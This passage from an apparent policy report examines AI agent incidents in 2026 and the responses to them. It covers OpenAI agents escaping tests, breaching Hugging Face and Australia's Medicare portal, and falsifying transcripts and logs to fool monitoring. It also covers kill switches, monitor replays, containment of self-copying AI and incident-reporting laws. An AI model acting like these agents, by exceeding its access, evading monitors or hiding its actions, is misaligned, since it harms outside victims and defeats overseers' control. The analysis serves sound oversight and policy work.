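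Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it cannot show whether OpenAI responded well. The scope excluded the company's own investigation, its planned fixes, the warnings in May and the later activity in its own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also points out that OpenAI asked them to study only a short period. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* calls the terms extremely restrictive and asks for the kind of access that US air-crash investigators get.

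METR has since proposed a broader kind of investigation, which would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would remove the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower first report can give the public the basic facts sooner, which is useful as long as the broader report follows.

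### Targets for alerts and shutdowns

OpenAI's August rule gives staff 30 minutes to clear a serious alert or pause the work. OpenAI also aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. The rule adds about 20% to computing costs, which makes it tempting to leave a model out.

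In November, OpenAI announced a shutdown system called Control Room. Each research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission before producing more output. The model stops producing output for a job within 35 seconds of a stop order. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the stop does not depend on the job's own code obeying it. If Control Room itself fails, every request is blocked, although The Insider reported that this setting at first covered only frontier research.

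The 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the order. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results, how often it has used the system, or how many stops were false alarms. The underlying research process may keep running without the model, so responders may have to stop it separately.

### The live test on 20 September

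A month after OpenAI announced its targets for alerts and pauses, an incident during training tested them. A model was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. When its search tool did not find enough, the model got around the network restrictions to question an outside chatbot. It first asked for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions, 14 of which included clues from the task.

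DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* gives the times from OpenAI's report. The chatbot first answered at 09:50, the monitoring system issued a top-priority alert at 10:02, and a person acknowledged it at 10:05. The run continued until 12:34.

| Step | Target | Hugging Face incident | 20 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Within 30 minutes | 11 days after agents reached the internet on 8 July | 12 minutes after the chatbot's first answer |
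| Clear the alert or stop the work | Within another 30 minutes | By the next day for the hacking test | About two and a half hours |
| Carry out an order to stop | 35 seconds, since November | Nine more days to shut down the last known version of the model family | Staff shut the run down by hand |

Detection had improved greatly, but the response was still slow. The 30-minute rule seems to have applied to this run. If it did, staff should have stopped the run by about 10:32, two hours before they did. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", and that this caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped at all.

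Control Room alone would not have solved that problem, because nobody had given a clear order. A better rule would name the person who must stop the run if the automatic system does not. OpenAI has also connected its monitor to Control Room so that the monitor can stop a run without waiting for a person. This will sometimes interrupt a harmless training run, but that is acceptable for an alert of the highest priority.

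Even if everyone meets the targets, an agent could have about an hour between its first suspicious action and the shutdown. A shutdown that fast would have been soon enough in July, when the agents took days to reach Hugging Face's systems. It would come too late to stop an agent that could do serious damage in ten minutes, so isolation still has to work.

### Why a replay is weaker evidence

OpenAI also ran its new monitoring on the records from July. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The agencies recommend this kind of check before a restart, and it is worth doing because a monitor that misses a known incident is clearly inadequate.

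Passing the replay is much less informative. OpenAI had studied the July incident in detail before running the replay, so it knew what the monitor had to catch. The recorded agents also could not react to the monitor. In a live run, agents might notice it and change their behaviour, and the July agents had already put a lot of effort into altering their own transcripts.

A replay doesn't test how staff respond either. The 30 hours would have helped only if somebody had acted on the alert, and on 27 June the people who received one let the test continue. Replaying a single incident also doesn't show how many false alarms the monitor would raise in an ordinary week. If staff receive two hundred a day, they may well dismiss a real alert.

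The September incident is stronger evidence than the replay because the model was acting freely and the staff had no warning. It exposed a weakness in the response that the replay could not have revealed. But OpenAI's later review found similar earlier attempts to reach the network, some of which its security systems had missed, so the 12-minute alert does not represent every case. A developer could learn more by staging breaches without warning the staff on duty, and recording both how long the alert takes to arrive and how long the staff take to stop the run.

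### Contractors and late warnings

An incident can also start with a misunderstanding between two companies. Anthropic blamed its own incidents mainly on faults in its test software and operations. Parnes adds that the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. It is debatable whether an attack on a real company in those conditions was "uninstructed", since the agent was following instructions that wrongly described its environment.

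The contract should name one party that has to test the connection immediately before each run, and neither company should rely on the other's description of it. A contractor may work for several developers, and the same faulty set-up could affect them all, so a contractor that finds a fault should have to warn every client, not only the one whose test went wrong. Participants in NIST's workshop on AI incidents likewise wanted contracts to state more clearly who must report an incident and what each supplier's duties are.

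The agencies' last three practices cover reporting. Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those whose systems it only passed through on the way to its target. They should share timelines with the victims' own responders, meet their legal reporting duties, and send further details to NIST and NSA voluntarily. They should also inform the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible".

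OpenAI notified Hugging Face of the breach the same day it learned what had happened, and told the public a day later. Its agents had also breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance, but OpenAI did not notify Australia until 84 days later, according to Parnes. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

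A long delay can mean that a company had not detected an incident or that it knew and had not reported it. Anthropic's monitoring failed for 72 days to detect that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. The 84-day figure in Australia's case does not separate the time before OpenAI discovered the breach from the time after. Developers should publish the dates when they discovered and reported a breach, because faster monitoring shortens only the time before discovery. An internal reporting deadline that starts when staff first suspect an outside victim would shorten the time after discovery.

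Parnes argues that the agencies have left victims out. By his count, agents probably took more than 80 unauthorised actions during training or testing, compared with the roughly 30 that developers disclosed, and about half of the incidents reached an outside party. None of the victim organisations he lists was training or testing an agent at the time, so the guidance was not mainly meant for them. As a security executive, Parnes has a commercial interest in the problem, and he does not discuss the recommended practice of notifying victims. But a notice that arrives after 84 days does little to help a victim limit the damage.

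He advises organisations to keep their own access records where an agent can't alter them, and to verify the agent's account of its actions. Hugging Face's experience supports this advice, because the company had detected the intrusion and replaced stolen credentials before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

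## Governments' emergency plans for AI

A developer can stop an agent on its own machines, but it can't order another company to switch off its servers or keep a hospital supplied when the computers that handle its deliveries are down. Governments have some of these powers and could acquire others. An emergency plan sets out who will use them and when.

### What a national plan has to settle

Suppose an agent has copied itself to rented servers in three countries and is disrupting payments in one of them. Officials there would need answers to five questions:

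- Who can declare an emergency, and on what evidence? If the rule is too strict, the agent keeps spreading while ministers wait for proof. If it is too loose, a false alarm could shut down healthy businesses.
- Who leads the response? The finance ministry understands payments and the cyber agency understands intrusions, but neither may know anyone at the developer.
- What must the developer tell the government? Officials need to know what the model can do, where it is running and how to stop it.
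- Which powers can stop the system? An order to the developer does not bind the companies that own the rented servers.
- How do other governments find out? The other two countries may not know that they are hosting the agent.

The London think tank Chatham House suggests preparing emergency powers that take effect automatically under specified conditions. These would let officials quickly demand data and temporarily restrict how companies operate their systems. The think tank also wants courts and transparency rules to limit these powers. These limits matter because outsiders will often struggle to verify an AI emergency, and a government could use a doubtful one to punish a company it dislikes.

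### Noticing an emergency and raising the alarm

Somani and colleagues at RAND studied emergencies in which people can no longer constrain an autonomous, general-purpose system. They found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

To improve detection, they first recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for recognising it, and that governments track computing resources. Detection now depends largely on developers' own tests and monitoring. There may be nobody monitoring an open model, which anyone can download and modify.

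The next step is escalation, for which RAND advises developers to write and rehearse procedures for raising the alarm. It advises governments to consider making incident reports compulsory and to protect employees who come forward. For containment, it advises developers to prepare fast, flexible measures and governments to help protect model weights from theft. Firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

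The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much an emergency response depends on detection. OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until 20 July 2026, a week after the attack ended, so even an immediate report to the government would have come too late to stop it. A shared definition could take years to negotiate, so until then a government could adopt a provisional trigger that is easy to check, such as an agent running on machines that its developer can't shut down.

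### Containing a system

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) focuses on what to do after a loss of control is detected. Its framework covers only catastrophic cases, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A response plan cannot help when control is impossible to regain, so governments have to prevent those cases. For the others, the framework sets out three steps: contain the system, neutralise the threat and recover.

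Containment means cutting off what an AI system needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and electricity. The right method depends on whether the system is resisting the people trying to stop it. If control has been lost by accident, for example because many trading agents are reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends "circuit breakers". These are automatic cut-offs that people can reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. If the system is deliberately resisting, officials should escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

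| Severity | If the system is resisting | If control has been lost by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no serious restrictions on infrastructure | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems | Automatic shutdowns and human checkpoints inside an organisation |
| Class 1: serious restrictions | Cutting networks and denying the system computing power | Emergency shutdowns of AI systems across a country |
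| Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting electricity and industrial production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Class 2 measures could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for them because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

The framework suggests using a class of containment once the damage from the incident exceeds roughly the damage the containment would cause. Officials should apply this test to the damage they expect to prevent, because an incident that is still spreading may have done little harm so far. For example, shutting down a group of data centres might cost $10 billion when the incident has cost only $1 billion. If the shutdown has a 20% chance of preventing another $100 billion of damage, it prevents $20 billion on average, which is more than it costs,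 so it is worth ordering now.

It may also be hard to tell deliberate resistance from an accident, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework does not explain how. The Hugging Face break-in had features of both. It grew partly out of tasks that had mistakenly been made impossible, but the agents also worked around OpenAI's controls and falsified records. When responders can't tell which they face, they should assume resistance and keep the system contained until they have checked.

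### When copies have spread

Containment can stop a system from operating without removing every copy of it. If officials then restore the network, the remaining copies may start running again. Gruetzemacher uses the term "threat neutralisation" for the work of preventing this, which has to come before officials lift the restrictions.

In one scenario, an AI system hides pieces of its weights on thousands of home devices before anyone contains it. It leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that the emergency is ending, the program reassembles the system, which now has information about how the authorities responded the first time.

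It would be difficult for an AI system to spread itself across home computers, because it would need login details for a huge number of devices and a large model split between them would run very slowly. But if it hid complete copies on rented servers instead, investigators would also struggle to find them all. If they have a 99% chance of finding each of 100 copies, and the searches are independent, they have only about a 37% chance of finding every one. They also won't know how many copies there were.

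The framework discusses two ideas from Vermeer, a RAND researcher: an AI system that hunts the rogue one, and a program that copies itself across computers and competes with the rogue system for resources. Both are hypothetical, and the hunting system would probably need about as much freedom as its target, so people could lose control of it too. The surest remedy is to leave the network off or replace the affected hardware, but Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would accept the consequences unless the damage had already been close to existential.

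A government has a much better chance of stopping a model before it spreads, while one company can still shut it down. This strengthens the case for protecting model weights and requiring early reports, even if some turn out to be false alarms.

### Preparing to survive the response

The final part of the framework is resilience, which means making sure that people can always shut down important systems and that society can manage without them. For example, power stations could have physical shutdown controls that no hacker can bypass, and robots could stop working unless they regularly receive authorisation from equipment under human control. Secure supplies of food, medicine and electricity would help society cope with a shutdown, and leaders will be more willing to switch off the network if they know people can get through a week without it.

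Gruetzemacher argues that resilience is politically easier to agree on than a pause in AI development. That is probably true of food and power reserves, which would also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack. Redesigning every large power station and robot is a much bigger undertaking, and by the framework's own account it is unclear who could manage it.

Circuit breakers for AI would also be harder to set up than those for stock markets. Regulators can choose a trigger for a trading halt by studying past crashes, but they have no comparable record of AI emergencies. They could start with breakers inside single companies, where a false alarm does less damage, and use the results to set up national ones.

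### What countries have in place

| | In force in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| China | An emergency law, a national plan that mentions AI, and guidance for AI services | Few rules aimed at catastrophic risks |
| Australia | A general crisis framework | No AI category, so it is unclear who would lead |
| United Kingdom | General emergency powers and a national cyber centre | No dedicated powers for an AI emergency |
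| European Union | Incident reporting, and powers over models on the market | Member states run most of the emergency response |
| United States | Existing powers, such as export controls | The federal role is still under review |

#### China

China has done the most to include AI in its national emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and rebuilding. Officials have used these phases for natural disasters, serious accidents and disease outbreaks. In February 2025, a new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention".

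China's Technical Committee 260, a national standards body, issued emergency guidance for generative AI services in September 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the guidance uses the same four phases, sorts incidents into ten categories and defines four levels of severity. Under the guidance, companies should prepare in advance, monitor continuously, act quickly and review their response afterwards. It also recommends automatic, real-time monitoring of user prompts and model outputs.

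The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) calls China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. This is somewhat generous, because listing the risk shows that the authorities take it seriously but doesn't provide a way to stop a model that is copying itself. Zhang and colleagues say China's preparations remain underdeveloped and that its AI rules mainly target harmful content and security problems.

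Zhang and colleagues recommend requiring Chinese developers to test for catastrophic capabilities and adopt safety frameworks. They compare these measures, which belong mostly to the first two phases, to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. China would still need detailed plans for response and recovery.

#### Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Australia's National AI Plan, released in December 2025, assigns AI incidents to the country's existing crisis framework. That framework gives each listed hazard a lead minister and a plan, but AI incidents don't fit neatly under any of the hazards. The closest is cyber incidents, for which the cybersecurity minister leads and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates.

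The Strategist objects that the framework defines a cyber incident as a threat to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon doesn't threaten any of these. The article also says that most AI developers and data-centre operators are unfamiliar with Australia's emergency system, and that the law on critical infrastructure does not treat frontier AI computing as a distinct source of risk. It proposes an AI crisis plan that sets out who can restrict access to a model, pause a service or isolate affected systems.

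The United Kingdom also relies on general powers. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption to supplies of money, food or energy. An agent that stopped payments across the country would probably qualify. Ministers would find it harder to justify using the Act against a model that had copied itself but not yet disrupted anything, although containment would work best then. The National Cyber Security Centre has a central role in responding to cyber crises. Chatham House would like AI safety institutes, such as the UK's, to have a formal role in AI crises as well.

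The European Union's arrangements are strongest at gathering information. Companies that follow its code of practice must report within two days any incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. They must also estimate when their models might pass the highest risk tier they have defined, which gives authorities time to prepare. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But national governments run most emergency services, so a report to Brussels helps in a crisis only if it quickly reaches the people who have to respond.

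#### The United States

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton leads the force, which answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office.

The White House has released few details about the AI task force. Its reported charter covers AI risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply, as well as biological threats, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force is to recommend how the government can respond better to such threats, and to consider whether AI companies should have a legal duty to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. According to STL.News'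 *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), it will also examine what the government could do under its existing powers.

The task force's report is due around 1 February 2027 if its 120 days began with the announcement. The charter covers much of what a national plan needs, but the task force must also consider American leadership in AI and the dangers of excessive regulation, so it cannot focus on emergency planning alone. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the initiative lacks a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Congress would probably have to act if the task force found that existing powers were too weak. The government had already tested one of those powers in June.

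### The order that switched off two models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The two products shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners.

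Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to R Street, a think tank that opposed the order, the models were off worldwide by midnight, less than seven hours after the letter arrived. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

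#### The disputed danger

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous Fable 5 was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account, which came from the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. In this account, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards in a way that Sacks likened to operating a cyber weapon. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

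Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without bypassing safeguards. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that Amazon's researchers had also used the technique to produce exploits, or working methods of attack. Anthropic replied that most of its models could do the same.

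Outsiders could not tell which side was right, because the government had published neither the order nor its evidence. Secrecy may sometimes be unavoidable at the start of an emergency, when publishing a method of attack could help criminals. For such cases, a plan could have independent technical experts examine the evidence in private within a few days.

#### The legal basis

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence to export something. The department can issue these notices quickly because it doesn't have to consult the public first, and it had often used them to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

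Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the law fits the order poorly. One rule the letter cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because customers receive the model's answers but never its weights or code.

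The government could argue that a rival can train its own model on a large number of those answers. But the department has previously said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

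#### How the order ended

The US government began to relax the order on 26 June. About 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The new terms, which Tech Policy Press quotes, also let Anthropic's foreign staff use the model again. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

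The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Anthropic also blocked most uses of the technique and admitted that its new filters might stop harmless requests more often.

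#### What the order could and couldn't stop

The order took effect quickly because Anthropic controlled access to both models. It would not have affected a stolen copy on someone else's computer. It also applied to the people using the models, so an agent that escaped during a test conducted by American staff would not have breached it. A government that wants to stop a runaway system needs the power to halt the system itself, including during training.

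The order also had side effects that would be dangerous in a real emergency. Rozenshtein warns that barring foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software risked losing service even if all their employees were American. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so companies with a tested fallback could switch to one of them. Any organisation that provides an essential service should have such a fallback ready.

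The government influenced OpenAI as well as Anthropic. OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and first gave the model to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman accepted the case for extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a transparent process set out in law. Such a law could keep the speed of the June order, exempt staff working on repairs, and make the order expire unless officials justify renewing it. Without such a process, companies have reason to suspect that a genuine emergency order is political. Anthropic and the administration were already in a legal dispute over the Pentagon's decision to stop working with the company.

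### Telling other countries

A national order has little effect on copies of an AI system running abroad. Axios reported that on 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel between the two countries for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned the next exchange for November at the latest.

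The channel could be most valuable in the first hours of an attack. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might suspect the US military. A quick message explaining what had happened, with technical details to help the victim stop the agents, could prevent retaliation. This requires the two sides to agree on what they will report and to believe each other's reports. The developer must also detect the incident and report it to the American government quickly.

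Chatham House recommends drafting international agreements before a crisis. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer to a group of gases called HFCs. Supporters had drafted a text years before enough countries were ready to accept it, so the countries agreed relatively quickly once they were ready.

A draft international agreement for AI emergencies would have to settle its main obligations and wording in advance, leave some parts adaptable to the crisis, and use existing bodies to enforce it. Countries could discuss the draft without committing to sign it, and could postpone the hardest questions, such as limits on sovereignty.

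The Kigali example gives more reason for optimism about drafting an AI agreement than about enforcing one. Its negotiators were adding to a treaty that already had members and working institutions, and no such treaty exists for AI. Compliance would also be harder to check, because a model is a file that someone can copy in secret, while factories make HFCs in quantities that inspectors can count. A modest agreement on whom to warn, how quickly and with what information would be easier to draft and test. Chatham House also proposes joint teams of technical experts from allied countries, perhaps organised through the existing network of AI safety institutes.

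### Whether AI needs its own plan

The best argument against a separate AI plan is that emergency services mostly deal with consequences. A hospital without electricity needs a generator, whether the cause was a storm, a criminal or an AI agent. Staff know the general plan because they use it several times a year, whereas they might not read a specialised plan until they need it. A specialised plan would also become outdated quickly, as one written for chatbots in 2023 would have been little help with the agents of 2026. Each additional plan can cause another dispute about who is in charge.

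Chatham House gives this view some support, finding that crises usually activate existing arrangements and seldom produce new ones. China, which The Strategist holds up as a model, also built its AI guidance on phases it already used for floods and epidemics, so it relies heavily on its general emergency system.

General emergency plans are less useful for stopping the source of the harm. A generator keeps the hospital running but does not stop the agent, and an emergency manager may not know which company trained the agent, where else it is running or who has the legal power to shut it down. If an agent copies itself onto other people's machines, that would normally count as a cyber incident for the machines' owners, so cyber teams can help them. But those teams may have no authority over the developer, and restoring one victim's systems does not stop the agent from attacking others.

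Governments should therefore keep one general crisis system and add a short AI section to it, listing current contacts at developers and data centres, the available legal powers and the steps for shutting down a model. The two sides in Australia are closer to this compromise than they appear. The government already intends to use its existing framework, and the AI plan proposed in The Strategist would work through the same national coordination body. Which minister would lead is still undecided.

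## Legal duties to plan, and outside checks

Developers' first safety frameworks were voluntary commitments, and a company that ignored its own framework usually broke no law. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since turned parts of this system into legal duties.

### How promises became law

American lawmakers mostly required developers to do what the leading ones already did. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) notes that major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but finds that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. It requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use.

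New York began with its own bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after a rewrite that used California's law as the base (City & State, 2025). An earlier amendment had removed a requirement for outside audits (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Legislators did win some stricter terms. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each risk, whereas a California framework must describe only how the developer "approaches" it (Route Fifty, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, 2025).

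Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which included the audit that New York had dropped. At the signing, Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president should be passing similar laws but had been unwilling to, according to the Springfield Business Journal.

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice describes one way to meet them, but developers may choose another, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

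Developers that sign the code promise to keep their frameworks "state-of-the-art" and to give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. They must reassess their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests the risks from one of their models are unacceptable. The incident can involve either their own models or "similar models", so a break-in by one company's AI agents could oblige its competitors to review their plans.

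| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same test, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same test as California | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk |
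| What they must publish | Framework, and a report on each new model | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Framework and model reports go to the AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Who audits | Nobody | Nobody | An independent third party, every year | Signatories assess their own compliance every year |
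| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statements in 2027; framework and audits on 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

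All three states also require developers to report an incident to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Smaller companies that train models above the computing threshold must report incidents too, but only large developers face penalties for failing to report.

### How OpenAI maps its practice onto the rules

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is the company's official framework in California and the public summary of its framework in the EU. OpenAI assigns responsibility for the California and EU rules to different companies in its group, and the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees risk for EU purposes.

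The document combines California's definition of catastrophe with the EU's list of four risks. It covers those risks when a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage in OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the upper two of the document's three tiers closely match the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels. For manipulation, the document does not describe the tiers and calls its approach exploratory.

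A single report on each model serves as both California's transparency report and the EU's model report. OpenAI's internal incident response plan uses broader definitions than the law. Staff first decide whether something is an AI safety incident and how severe it is, and then whether any law requires a report. This order is sensible because an engineer who notices an agent somewhere it shouldn't be can report it without first checking the legal definitions.

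The mapping is weakest for internal use. OpenAI applies the document's risk assessments to models it has released, but to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The main incidents of 2026 happened during testing and training, so it matters which cases OpenAI includes. The public document also gives no forecast of when a model might pass the highest tier reached so far. The EU code requires such forecasts, but OpenAI may have put them in the version it gives the AI Office.

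### Who would have to report an incident

Suppose a large developer operates in all three states and has signed the EU code. It is testing a new coding agent that only its own staff will use. On the morning of Monday 1 March 2027, staff discover that the agent left its test environment overnight and broke into a delivery company's servers, causing $2 million of damage. Nobody is hurt. At 3 p.m. on Wednesday, investigators establish that the agent also altered its logs so that the monitoring software would detect only harmless actions.

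On Monday, this is already a control incident by the US agencies' definition, but probably not a "critical safety incident" in any of the three states. Their laws share a definition with four parts:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
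- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The first and third parts require someone to be hurt. The second probably requires catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth part applies, and only after investigators find the altered logs on Wednesday. If the agent had broken into the same servers without hiding anything, the developer would probably not have had to tell any of the three states.

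| Law | Is a report due? | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Probably, because of the altered logs | Office of Emergency Services | 18 March, counting from Wednesday |
| New York | Probably, for the same reason | The AI office in the Department of Financial Services | 3 p.m. on Saturday 6 March |
| Illinois | Probably, if the reporting duty has begun | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 3 p.m. on Saturday 6 March |
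| EU code | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | 6 March, counting from Monday |

The fourth part of the states' definition is the most open to dispute. The developer could say that one break-in at a delivery company shows no increased risk of a catastrophe. A regulator could reply that an agent able to hide its actions from monitoring could do the same inside a power company. The regulator's reading seems better, but the developer decides first whether to report, and if it doesn't, the state may never learn that the incident might have met the definition.

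It is also unclear when the exception for tests applies. An ordinary coding test isn't designed to provoke deception, but the developer might claim the exception if the agent had been in a hacking test, as OpenAI's agents were in July 2026. That claim would be weak, because asking an agent to attack a computer doesn't invite it to falsify its logs.

The laws also differ on when the reporting deadline starts to run. California counts 15 days from "discovering" the incident, which could mean Monday, when staff found the break-in, or Wednesday, when they found the deception. New York and Illinois count 72 hours from when the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. This is a better rule because a company can't postpone the deadline by continuing to investigate. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*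 and the California law both let the developer correct its report later, so it loses little by reporting early.

The start date for incident reporting is less clear in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a start date of 2028 for frameworks and audits but gives no separate date for incident reports. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the law's expected effective date, with most of the practical duties following by 2028. A cautious developer would assume it must report incidents from 1 January 2027.

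The EU deadline depends on how serious the breach is and whether the rule covers a break-in at another company. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the deadline as five days for "a serious cybersecurity breach". The two-day deadline would apply if the delivery company counted as critical infrastructure and the disruption was serious and irreversible. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a reasonable suspicion that the model caused such a disruption is enough, and the code also covers serious damage to property. It is also uncertain how far the reporting duty extends to a model that nobody outside the company can use, but the code calls for signatories to manage risks during development, which favours reporting.

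None of the three state laws requires the developer to tell the delivery company, though other laws may. Australia waited 84 days to hear about its Medicare portal, which shows why an incident plan should include notifying the victim as well as the regulators. The simplest approach is to set one internal deadline for every notice, such as 48 hours from the first suspicion that an agent has left its limits.

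### What each outside check can see

The government learns from an incident report only what the developer has noticed and decided to report. Outside checks can uncover more, but each reveals different things about the company.

Pre-release testers see how a model behaves in their own tests. Their results can contradict the developer, as the UK AI Security Institute's did for Astra. But they see little of how the company works, and in the invented case they would test the agent only after the break-in, or not at all, because the developer had no plan to release it.

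Outside reviewers of a risk report, such as those who have reviewed Anthropic's, see the company's whole argument and can look for gaps in it, but they depend on the evidence the company includes. They might ask why the report doesn't mention log tampering, but they couldn't find any tampering without access to the records.

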